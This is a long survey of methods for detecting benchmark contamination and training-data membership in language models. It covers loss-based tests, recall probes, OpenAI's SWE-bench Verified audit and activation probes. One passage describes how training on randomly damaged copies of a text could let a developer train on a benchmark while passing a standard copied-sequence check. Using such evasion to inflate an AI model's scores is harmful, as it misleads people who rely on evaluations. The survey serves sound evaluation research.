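A novel's sentence of 10 to 16 words gives a test little to work with, but a benchmark question with its answer is often much longer. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of these longer items in *OLMO-DETECT*. The items come from all stages of OLMo 2's training, including the late stages where developers add selected data and teach the model to follow instructions. The researchers matched members and non-members on word frequencies, and on date and quality where they could. They rejected any non-member that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. The matching seems to have worked, because a blind word-counting classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text.

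They ran 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68. The zlib test, one of the oldest and simplest, reached it, as did a test trained on labeled examples. Min-K%++ scored only 0.56, below the 0.66 for plain Min-K%, perhaps because its correction removes part of the signal. These averages hide large differences between types of text. The table below shows some of them, using only the tests that did reasonably well overall:

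| Type of text | Stage of training | Average copies per member | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Early | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | Early | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| General web pages | Early | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| Math questions from a web forum | Middle | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K, school math problems | Middle | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| User conversations with a chatbot | Late | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K with worked solutions | Late | 1.3 | 0.90 |
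| MATH, competition problems with worked solutions | Late | 1.5 | 0.74 |

These results agree with Duan and colleagues and with Nik Khah for most text, but not for mathematics from purpose-built datasets. On GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the zlib test had an AUC of 0.99 for the largest OLMo 2 model, and results for OLMo 3 were similar. The GSM8K problems had six copies or fewer, so Nik Khah's threshold of about a thousand copies does not apply to all text.

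Neither the number of copies nor the stage of training explains why these problems are so easy to detect. General web pages had more copies, and chatbot conversations from the last stage scored only 0.62. Length may help, since a GSM8K item runs to about 200 tokens, but the academic papers were longer. The similarity of the problems to one another may also help, though Shi and colleagues do not test this. If unseen problems have similar losses, even a small reduction from training will stand out. The same reduction would be harder to notice among academic papers, which vary widely in difficulty. Near copies that exact counting misses could also contribute.

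When Shi and colleagues picked OLMo-Detect's members at random instead of matching them, the loss test's AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29, while the zlib test's fell by 0.31. An unmatched benchmark can therefore make a test look much better or much worse.

These tests are all fairly weak, so they might miss a trace that a better test would find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) address this possibility in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the revised version of their LiRA study. LiRA corrects for an item's difficulty far better than zlib can. Its AUC was below 0.7 in typical training, and as low as 0.55 for some model sizes, which is only slightly better than the simple tests usually achieve on ordinary text. Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. For one small model, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass through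 its data and 0.74 after two passes through half as much. For another, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the verdicts on individual items were reliable. They trained a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only their order. The overall AUC was about 0.75 every time. But with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 2 percent, the verdicts on 18 percent of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, even though each text had the same number of exposures in every run.

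Timing may be part of the reason, because texts from near the end of training were generally easier to detect than earlier ones. Banaei and colleagues detected documents that they had inserted only once into OLMo 2's training data, and adding them late in training may have helped.

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights. Results for larger models could be stronger, but in OLMo-Detect the average for the more effective tests rose from 0.61 at 1 billion weights to 0.68 at 13 billion, and then only to 0.69 at 32 billion.

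### Later training can hide the trace

Developers of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning hides earlier contamination. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on half of the questions from six benchmarks, paired with answers written by a stronger model, and on other, uncontaminated data. The other half of the questions served as non-members. Since developers rarely publish the reasoning text they train on, Wang and colleagues applied the tests to answers that the contaminated model wrote.

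At first the contamination was fairly easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.89 for LiRA and 0.75 for the loss test. Training on only uncontaminated problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, lowered the AUC to 0.80 for LiRA and 0.61 for the loss test. With more training, the loss and Min-K% tests approached chance.

The contaminated model largely kept its advantage after reinforcement learning. Its average score was still 5 percentage points above that of a clean model given the same further training, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Ordinary training on more clean examples did not hide the trace either.

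The cause seems to be a detail of GRPO called clipping. The model writes a batch of answers, and training then updates the weights several times using that batch. For each token, GRPO tracks a ratio:

ratio = probability under the updated model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

If the ratio moves too far from 1, clipping stops the token from pushing the model further in the same direction. For example, if a token in a good answer rises in probability from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3. With a typical limit of 1.2, that token no longer affects the update.

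Wang and colleagues argue that clipping affects unseen questions more. The model's correct answers to those questions vary more, and clipping tends to remove the influence of unusual ones. Training then concentrates on the typical correct answers, and the loss falls further on unseen questions than on seen ones, which already had a low loss, so the gap between them shrinks. The mathematical argument makes several simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports it. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the loss test's AUC fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14.

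Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. The OLMo 2 models in OLMo-Detect had also undergone reinforcement learning, and the GSM8K problems they had trained on were still easy to detect. But OLMo-Detect's tests used the text of the item, while Wang and colleagues used the model's own answers. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning also included GSM8K problems, which could have refreshed the trace.

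Contamination can also leave very little trace from the start. Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned well and, as a final training step, trained them only on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48 to 60 percent. Yet LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.66 across the four models, and most other tests were close to chance. In the plotted examples, the models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the benchmark as on the questions they had trained on. They had apparently learned something useful for the whole benchmark, so the training questions no longer stood out.

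### What a weak trace means for an honest answer

If a model's weights and the text in its prompt give it almost no way to tell an item it was trained on from a similar one it wasn't, even an honest answer can't be much better than a guess.

Suppose a model's only evidence has an AUC of 0.60, the figure for Nik Khah's ordinary sentences. Suppose also that the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, and that half of the items are members. The model's yes-or-no answers could then be right at most about 57 percent of the time. If it had to limit false claims of recognition to 1 percent of non-members, it would recognize about 2.5 percent of members. With an AUC of 0.90, the figure for GSM8K with worked solutions, it could be right at most about 82 percent of the time, and it would recognize about 30 percent of members under the same limit.

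A model that gives a probability can express its uncertainty accurately in both cases. With the weaker evidence, the probability should nearly always be close to 50 percent, and one above 67 percent would be justified for only about one item in forty. A confident "yes" or "no" would usually be unjustified, even when correct. The model could do better on a famous line, but perhaps only by using the fact that web data contains many copies of *Pride and Prejudice*.

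These limits depend on the evidence available to the model, which may differ from what a membership test uses. Most of the tests above use only token probabilities, and a model's internal activations might hold more information. A test may also have evidence the model lacks, such as results from comparison models.

Two models trained on the same data in different orders could give different but accurate reports of whether they recognize an item, because the order affects which traces survive.

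## Asking a model to reproduce the item

Membership tests give only weak evidence about most single items. In a recall probe, a researcher asks the model for the item's content and compares the output with the original. This works on commercial models that return only text, and a close match can be far more convincing than a low loss. But it is hard to rule out sources other than training, such as the prompt or a good guess from context.

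### Completing an item from its opening

The most common recall probe is *prefix completion*:

1. Cut the item in two, for example after 60 percent of its words.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, with no instructions.
3. Let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token, so that chance plays no role.
4. Compare the continuation with the real second part.

The strictest comparison requires the model's output to match the original item exactly. A looser one, ROUGE-L, scores how many words the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Researchers often count a score of 0.75 or more as memorization.

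*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test gives a false alarm. It ran seven open models on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 contest took place after all seven models had finished training, so none could have memorized its problems.

The results depended heavily on how many words remained after the opening. With a 60 percent opening, more than a third of the MATH-500 problems had at most 8 words left. Under the ROUGE-L rule, the test flagged Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5 percent of those problems, but on only 5.5 percent of the problems with at least 25 words left. On the AIME problems, exact match gave no false alarms with openings of 40 or 60 percent. With 80 percent, it wrongly flagged 8.6 percent of model-problem pairs overall and 6.2 percent for the 2026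 contest alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that an 80 percent opening leaves out.

Stock phrases explained only about a fifth of the MATH-500 flags. More often, the opening of a problem determined its ending, for instance when the last words repeated a quantity already defined. Anand therefore did a second count, which included only problems that models from other families mostly failed to complete. This reduced the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 percent of MATH-500, while no model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family had more than 1.6 percent flagged. The remaining Qwen2.5 flags are good evidence of exposure, but this filter would also discard a famous problem that every family had trained on.

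### Adding the dataset's name

A researcher can tell the model which dataset a text comes from when asking it to complete the text. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Time Travel in LLMs*. In their *guided instruction*, they named the dataset and the part of it, such as the test set, gave the beginning of an item, and asked for the rest exactly as it appeared in the dataset. They also used a *general instruction*, in which they asked for a completion without naming the dataset.

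Golchin and Surdeanu tested ten items at a time and used two rules to decide whether the model had trained on that part of the dataset. One rule required the completions to overlap significantly more with the originals when the prompt named the dataset. The other required GPT-4 to identify at least one exact match or two near-exact matches. The second rule worked better, agreeing with human experts in 92 to 100 percent of cases, but the experts were also judging the completions and had no access to training records. As a further check, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and the method then found exact copies from all three.

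They argued that only contamination could explain an improvement from adding the dataset's name to the instruction. One of their examples, from WNLI, suggests another explanation. In WNLI, the second sentence often replaces a pronoun in the first with a noun. The first text in the example describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When the instruction included the dataset's name, GPT-4 produced the exact second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." A model that knew WNLI's format could have written that without having seen this item. The guided instruction, which included the name, also required an exact match, while the general one did not, so the name was not the only difference.

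### Picking the original from altered copies

A model may be unable to recite a text but still pick it out from similar ones. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) tests this with multiple-choice questions. The options are the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these".

Models tend to favor certain answer positions, so the quiz starts with a round that contains only altered copies. In one such round of 100 questions about AG News, a collection of news articles, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. The researchers then placed the originals in each of those three positions in turn, and GPT-4 picked them 88, 80 and 75 times.

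The best evidence for the quiz comes from items planted in training. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. In quizzes made up only of these planted items, the models picked the original 70 to 87 percent of the time, compared with at most 5 percent in quizzes made up only of other items from the same datasets. When half the items were planted, the models picked the original for most of the planted items, but also for 10 to 26 percent of the others. Guided completion detected only 0 to 1 percent of the planted items. Because both groups came from the same dataset, knowing its style would not have been enough to tell them apart. But the models were trained on the planted items recently, which makes those items easier to recognize than a text seen once in the main stage of training.

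*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to books. Models had to pick the original passage from a set that also held three paraphrases written by Claude 2, and they saw the four options in all 24 possible orders. The paper compared each model's accuracy on a book with its accuracy on books published in 2023 or later, which it could not have trained on. In older books suspected of being in their training data, ChatGPT picked the original about 72 percent of the time and Claude 2.1 about 73 percent. When asked to complete the passages from a short opening, they succeeded only 1 to 8 percent of the time.

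The older books differ from the newer ones in style as well as exposure, so a model may score higher on them because old-fashioned prose is easier to tell from a modern paraphrase. Ten people who took the test did slightly better on the newer books, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a model may be more sensitive to style than they were. Scores also depend on which model wrote the altered copies. Duarte and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 separated old books from new ones better when a Claude model had written the paraphrases (an AUC of 0.95) than when ChatGPT had (0.88). In the Data Contamination Quiz, GPT-4 sometimes both wrote the altered copies and took the test, so it may have scored high partly because it could spot its own edits.

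These results come from models that are now several generations old, but the method is still useful for judging familiarity reports. In a quiz, unlike a loss test, the model chooses an answer, so the planted-item results show that a trace of exposure can affect its choices. They do not show that the model connects those choices with its training, since it could be picking the wording that is easiest for it to predict.

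### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and its changes must pass tests that it cannot see. The fix that the project's developers adopted, called the *gold patch*, is public, so a model may have trained on it.

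In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The first was that many tasks were faulty. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. The second was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a required parameter that the issue did not specify.

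OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It had up to 15 turns to get details of the task out of the target model. It could change the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the user's message, and could write the first words of the target's reply.
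3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained. Each reply also received a contamination rating from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could change its approach in response to earlier replies.
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the target too much information.
5. OpenAI manually reviewed the strong cases that it published.

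The second judge was essential because GPT-5 had the answer. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could have revealed the patch to the target piece by piece, and the target would then have seemed to recall the patch when it was only repeating it.

OpenAI published one example for each target model, and Gemini 3 Flash's is the most convincing. The prompt asked for the full text and patch of a task from Django, a web framework, but gave only the task's ID, which contains no details of either. Gemini described the problem correctly, although not word for word, and reproduced the patch with the right file, line numbers and change to the pattern that checks usernames.

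GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and most of the issue's title, about an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the two lines the patch added, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in a different place, so it had apparently recalled the text of the fix without its position. Some Django sites identify users by email address, and the real patch looks for that address before checking whether the username is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks the username first, so it would reject those logins.

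Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and the code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost word for word. The gold patch deleted these lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and Claude could have learned them from any earlier copy of the file. The match is strong evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix or the benchmark.

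OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It did not publish the number of strong cases or try the same probing on tasks the models could not have seen. The closest comparison is SWE-bench Pro, another public benchmark. The same method found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The new version stops models from looking up solutions during the test, but they may still have memorized them in training. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorization and leaving the flagged problems out of the headline scores.

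### Naming the file that contains the bug

Researchers can also test for memory by asking a question that the prompt should not contain enough information to answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or file list, and asked them to name a file that the fix had changed.

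On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60 to 76 percent of the time, and o3 scored highest. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 53 percent, although a chart in the paper shows one model at 56. The gap remained when the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path or an import statement, with o3 scoring 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 47 percent on the other projects.

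A model's general knowledge of a project, like that of an experienced Django developer, doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage. The same chart shows only 43 to 59 percent on mostly newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, about the same as on the outside projects. But newer issues may be harder, or concern files that developers have since moved. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are also unusually clear, because reviewers selected them for clarity.

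Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* and found a larger gap. Given only the issue text, the models named every changed file for 63 to 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 8 to 19 percent on two other benchmarks. Part of this gap could exist because the other benchmarks' fixes involve more files. When the researchers required only one correct file, the figures were 71 to 73 percent and 30 to 45 percent.

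They also gave the models a list of each project's files. Claude 3.5 then named at least one correct file for 84 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues and 87 percent of issues in a set from January 2025. Without the list, it had apparently done worse on the January 2025 set because it didn't know the file names, rather than because it failed to understand the issues. This is consistent with the model having seen more of the SWE-bench projects in training, but it does not show that the model had seen the particular fixes.

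Liang and colleagues also asked models to write functions that had been part of a fix, after removing them from the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9 percent of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote also appeared in the real function, compared with 18.2 percent on newer issues from the same projects. In their prefix completion test, Claude 4 Opus completed at least one section of the fix exactly in 31.6 percent of tasks. This result is harder to interpret because some sections may be short and easy to guess, and they made no comparison with unseen code.

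A model may produce a correct solution without recalling it from training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review, which found that the issue text or its comments contained the solution for 32.67 percent of successful SWE-bench patches.

### A study of MMLU without unseen questions

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. They concluded that the models had memorized most of its questions, but the study's design does not support this conclusion.

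Their main test hid part of a question and asked the model to restore it. In one version, the hidden part was a wrong answer option, and the model had to reproduce at least half of its words. In the other, it was the longest substantial word in the question, which the model had to reproduce exactly. Success in either version counted as a sign of memorization, and on average the models succeeded on 72.5 percent of the 513 questions.

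Reddy and Karmakar compared the models' success rate with that of random guessing, which they put at about 5 percent for partly restoring an option and almost zero for the missing word. But language models are trained to predict missing words from context. If three options read "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", a model can probably guess that the fourth is "neither I nor II" without having seen the question. Five of the models restored the wrong option word for word 13 to 21 percent of the time. Some of that could be real recall, but nobody can tell how much because the study had no new questions of the same kind for comparison.

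The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a technical fault, perhaps an error in extracting its final answers from long reasoning text. In a related experiment, it answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, when random guessing would give 25 percent. In the restoration test, it never produced a hidden word or option exactly, while the other models restored at least half of the hidden words. Yet it had the highest score for partly restoring options. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as "distributed memorization", in which the model stores ideas without their wording, but that seems less likely than an extraction error.

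The study also rewrote 100 questions and found that average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points when the new wording referred to key terms indirectly. Indirect wording can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original. A second table breaks the same results down by subject but gives an average fall of 11.5 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Two other claims have similar problems. The study estimates that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 points, but it did not measure any gain. It multiplied accuracy by the share of questions found online and a fixed factor of 0.4. It also claims that science and mathematics was the most contaminated category in all three experiments, but law and ethics had the largest falls in the rewording experiment.

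### When successful recall shows exposure

Every recall probe needs a control that uses text the model did not see in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model asked to repeat a sentence from its training data will usually succeed, but it will do equally well with a new sentence. A less obvious case is a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. On Llama 2, it worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

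Their solution is to run exactly the same probe on comparable unseen passages. Each passage receives a score, such as the probability that the model will produce it from its opening. For a suspect passage, they compute

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect one, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. A researcher who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent can conclude that the model memorized the passage. This conclusion is valid only if the unseen passages are comparable to the suspect one, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

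The correction for ordinary prediction is large for short passages. OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data when 10 tokens were missing. It succeeded about 24 percent as often on unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of its apparent recall was ordinary prediction.

Liu and colleagues seem to raise a more basic objection, since their retrained models could complete text that they had removed from the training data. Near copies left in the data explain most of those cases, but they also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts, including a news article and a blog post, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between capitals and lower case. Models trained on these versions could often complete the original. One with only 0.5 billion weights completed a text word for word,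 although about half the tokens in each version were random.

A developer could use this method to train a model on a benchmark while passing a standard check for copied sequences. The method does not show that a model can recite a long, unpredictable text without exposure to its content. Cooper and colleagues count near copies as exposure, which covers most of the retraining results. The damaged versions are harder to classify, because none of them needs to be a near copy, but together they contain the whole text.

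Successful recall can prove exposure if the reproduced part is long, the prompt does not reveal it, and the same probe rarely works on comparable unseen text. It does not show where the model saw the text. A model that reproduces a gold patch may have learned it from the benchmark, the project's code or a discussion of the bug. Recall also does not show that memory improved the model's score, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

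### When failed recall shows very little

A model can fail to recite an item even when the probabilities it assigns show clear evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books and counted a 50-token passage as evidence of memorization if its probability exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. If the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.4, the passage would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. That is above all of these thresholds, but someone sampling responses at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see the passage once.

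Tests on models with known training data also show how much recitation misses. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the first 50 tokens of documents and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced. This measure separated whole datasets that the models had trained on from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.73, but only 0.53 and 0.54 for two OLMo models. The researchers' own test, which checks whether related text in the prompt changes the model's next-token predictions, reached 0.95. The newer datasets may differ in ways unrelated to exposure, which could inflate both results, but recitation clearly missed information available in the models' output.

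Later training can also suppress recall. An earlier study that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60 percent of each problem. Two DeepSeek models, made by training Qwen2.5-Math models further on reasoning examples, could exactly complete almost no problems that models from other families couldn't. They may still benefit from the earlier exposure, though Anand did not test this. Commercial models may refuse to reproduce text that looks copyrighted, even if they can.

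A small sample makes a negative result even weaker. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that audits rarely state how much contamination they could have detected. Suppose a model was trained on 5 percent of a benchmark's questions and can recite a tenth of those. A probe of 100 random questions would find nothing about 61 percent of the time. With ten questions, the sample size in Golchin and Surdeanu's first study, it would find nothing 95 percent of the time.

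A recall test can reveal a false denial more easily than a false claim of recognition. If a model denies having seen a question but then recites its last 40 words, which comparable models cannot guess, the denial is almost certainly wrong. A model that reports having seen a question but cannot recite it may still be right, so checking its report requires evidence other than recall.

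## Signals of recognition inside the model

A model that cannot recite a training item may still process it differently from a new one. In open models, researchers can look for that difference in the *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it reads. For each token, every layer updates a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it to the next layer. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's version only, so a middle layer could hold information about whether an item was in the training data that hardly affects the predicted probabilities.

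### Building a membership probe

A probe for membership is usually a logistic regression, which gives each number in the activations a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and an item scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

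Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, were apparently the first to use a large language model's activations in this way. A probe needs labeled examples, but outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so they made their own:

1. Collect about 200 texts that the target model cannot have trained on, either because they are newer than the model or because ChatGPT wrote them for the purpose.
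2. Pick half of the texts at random and train a copy of the target model on them.
3. Run all the texts through the copy, each followed by a question about whether the statement is correct, and record one layer's activations at the last token.
4. Fit a probe that separates the two halves.
5. Run the texts of unknown status through the original model and apply the probe to their activations.

On one small model, the added question raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.59, perhaps because the model gathers more information about the whole text when asked to judge it.

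On WikiMIA, the probe's AUC was about 0.70 for a Pythia model and 0.68 for OPT, another open model. The best of the older tests reached 0.66 on each. On a new set of academic abstracts, the probe scored 0.57 to 0.60. When Liu and colleagues tried the probe on a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with benchmark questions, it scored 0.54 on questions inserted once and 0.52 on questions from a different benchmark inserted twice.

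The members in step 2 were chosen at random, so the probe could not have learned to detect dates from its training examples. But in both WikiMIA and the abstracts, the members are older than the non-members. A direction that marks texts the copy was just trained on might also respond to any text on a subject that the model's training data covers well, and older subjects get more coverage. The near-chance scores on the deliberately contaminated model are probably a better guide to what the probe can do after one or two exposures.

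### What else a probe can pick up

A probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit them perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Researchers therefore score it on held-out items. They also shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, which should give an AUC close to 0.5. If the AUC is clearly higher, something in the procedure is inflating it, such as reporting only the best of many layers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that choosing among 29 layers slightly inflates a probe's score even when there is no signal to find.

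A blind baseline is needed to reveal real differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with training, because shuffling cannot reveal them. Kazei compared probes with classifiers that had only the question and simple facts about it, such as its topic. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer beat them by 7.4 points.

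Trivial differences can separate familiar items from unfamiliar ones. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish models, the number of tokens in an athlete's name separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.68, even though the researcher had roughly matched the lengths of the names. *WildTrace* (2026) reports that texts from different domains can get very different membership scores even when the model trained on none of them.

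Some of the highest scores in this field are therefore hard to interpret. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on attention patterns, which describe how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next. Its AUC was as high as 0.996 on WikiMIA, where a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.99.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracked which digit a model favored at each layer just before it gave a numerical answer. Models tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers when a math problem was contaminated, and a small classifier trained on these patterns had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. But the "contaminated" problems came from older benchmarks and the model could complete them word for word, while the "clean" ones came from newer benchmarks. The groups may therefore have differed in difficulty as well as exposure, and a model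 might settle early on an easy problem it had never seen. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained a model on a set of problems for 32 passes. The classifier then flagged at most 45 percent of them, up from 2 percent, although the model could complete 79 percent exactly. The pattern responds to training, but the classifier misses many problems the model has memorized.

Even a good blind baseline may be too weak a control. A large model's activations represent things about a text that word counts miss, such as that it describes a recent event without giving the year. A probe could use that information to beat the baseline without detecting any trace of exposure. The best protection is to assign items to the training data at random, as Banaei and colleagues did, so that the items included and those left out have no other systematic differences.

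### Probing released models

*From Representation to Readout* used both shuffled labels and a blind baseline. In one test, it applied probes to Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on the WikiMIA-2024-Hard dataset. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) designed this dataset in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* to reduce the usual differences between old and new texts. Its members are Wikipedia summaries as they stood at the end of 2016, and its non-members are versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later, with lengths within 20 percent of the originals.

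The probe's AUC peaked at 0.78, around layer 20, well above the blind baseline. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that, in a separate test, a text-only classifier scored 0.58 on the same set and 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, a similar set that uses different articles for members and non-members. Using two versions of the same article evidently removes most of the difference that a simple classifier can detect, but not all of it, since a newer summary may mention a later job, a death or a change of name. Alibaba has not published Qwen2's training data, so the membership labels are assumptions based on dates.

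The other test used Tulu 3, an open model with published post-training data, the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. The labels came from the actual training mix rather than from dates. The probes' AUCs peaked at about 0.55 on a collection of multilingual instructions from that data and about 0.61 on a collection of chatbot conversations. The second score is close to the 0.62 that the better membership tests achieved on chatbot conversations in OLMo-Detect, which suggests that activations may not reveal much more than token probabilities do.

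### Decodable and used information

A membership probe gives a single yes-or-no score for a whole item. To get more detail, the researchers behind *From Representation to Readout* looked at each token of an item's text, such as the reference solution to a math problem. At each layer, they measured how much information about the next token the activations contained, and how much of it the model's own output step could extract. This required three losses for each token:

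- The *null loss* comes from a guess that uses only how common each token is in the solutions.
- The *probe loss* comes from a linear probe trained to predict the next token from that layer's activations.
- The *lens loss* comes from sending that layer's activations straight to the model's final output step, which converts activations into token probabilities.

The *decodable-information score* D, the *used-information score* U and the gap G between them are then averages over all the tokens. For layer ℓ,

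D(ℓ) = average of (null loss − probe loss)

U(ℓ) = average of (null loss − lens loss)

G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) = average of (lens loss − probe loss)

Suppose the next token in a solution is "prime". The null guess gives it a probability of 0.01, the probe gives it 0.20, and the model's output step gives it 0.05. The losses are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00, so for this token D is 3.00, U is 1.61 and G is 1.39. The layer contains more information about the token than the output step can extract from it. In the original model, D was already positive in the early layers, while U started below zero and rose until the gap between them had mostly closed.

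"Used" and "readout" have a narrow meaning in this study. They refer to predicting the next token of the item, and nobody asked the model whether it had seen the item before. A model could have a high U on a solution it had trained on and still answer "no" to that question. Nor does a high score by itself indicate membership, because a good model also predicts new text well. To isolate the effect of membership, the researchers compared how the scores changed during training:

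DiD[X] = (average change in X for members) − (average change in X for non-members)

In DiD[X], DiD stands for difference-in-differences, and X can be D, U or G. If training lowers U by 0.60 for members and by 0.80 for non-members, DiD[U] is +0.20. Both groups have become harder to predict, but members less than non-members.

### How the type of training changes the trace

The researchers applied these measures to Tulu 2 7B, an earlier model, with competition math problems as the items. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the text of its examples, both D and U rose more for members than for non-members. The differences grew with more passes through the problems.

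They also tried reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reconstructing an item, a technique for bringing out existing memories. It lowered U for all problems, by as much as 0.83, but less for members. DiD[U] reached +0.18 on AIME contest problems and +0.20 on olympiad problems. D showed no comparable difference, so this training mainly changed how strongly the model's predictions reflected information already in its activations. They then copied activations between the original and trained models to find where the effect arose. They traced it to between layers 8 and 20 for the olympiad problems, but could only tell that it came after layer 8 for AIME.

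These experiments were small, with 32 AIME problems or 64 olympiad problems in each run. Ordinary membership probes did badly at this scale. On the olympiad problems, their AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers and did not clearly improve after fine-tuning, while the loss test on the same fine-tuned model scored 0.61. A failed probe therefore does not show that training left no trace, even when it has access to every layer.

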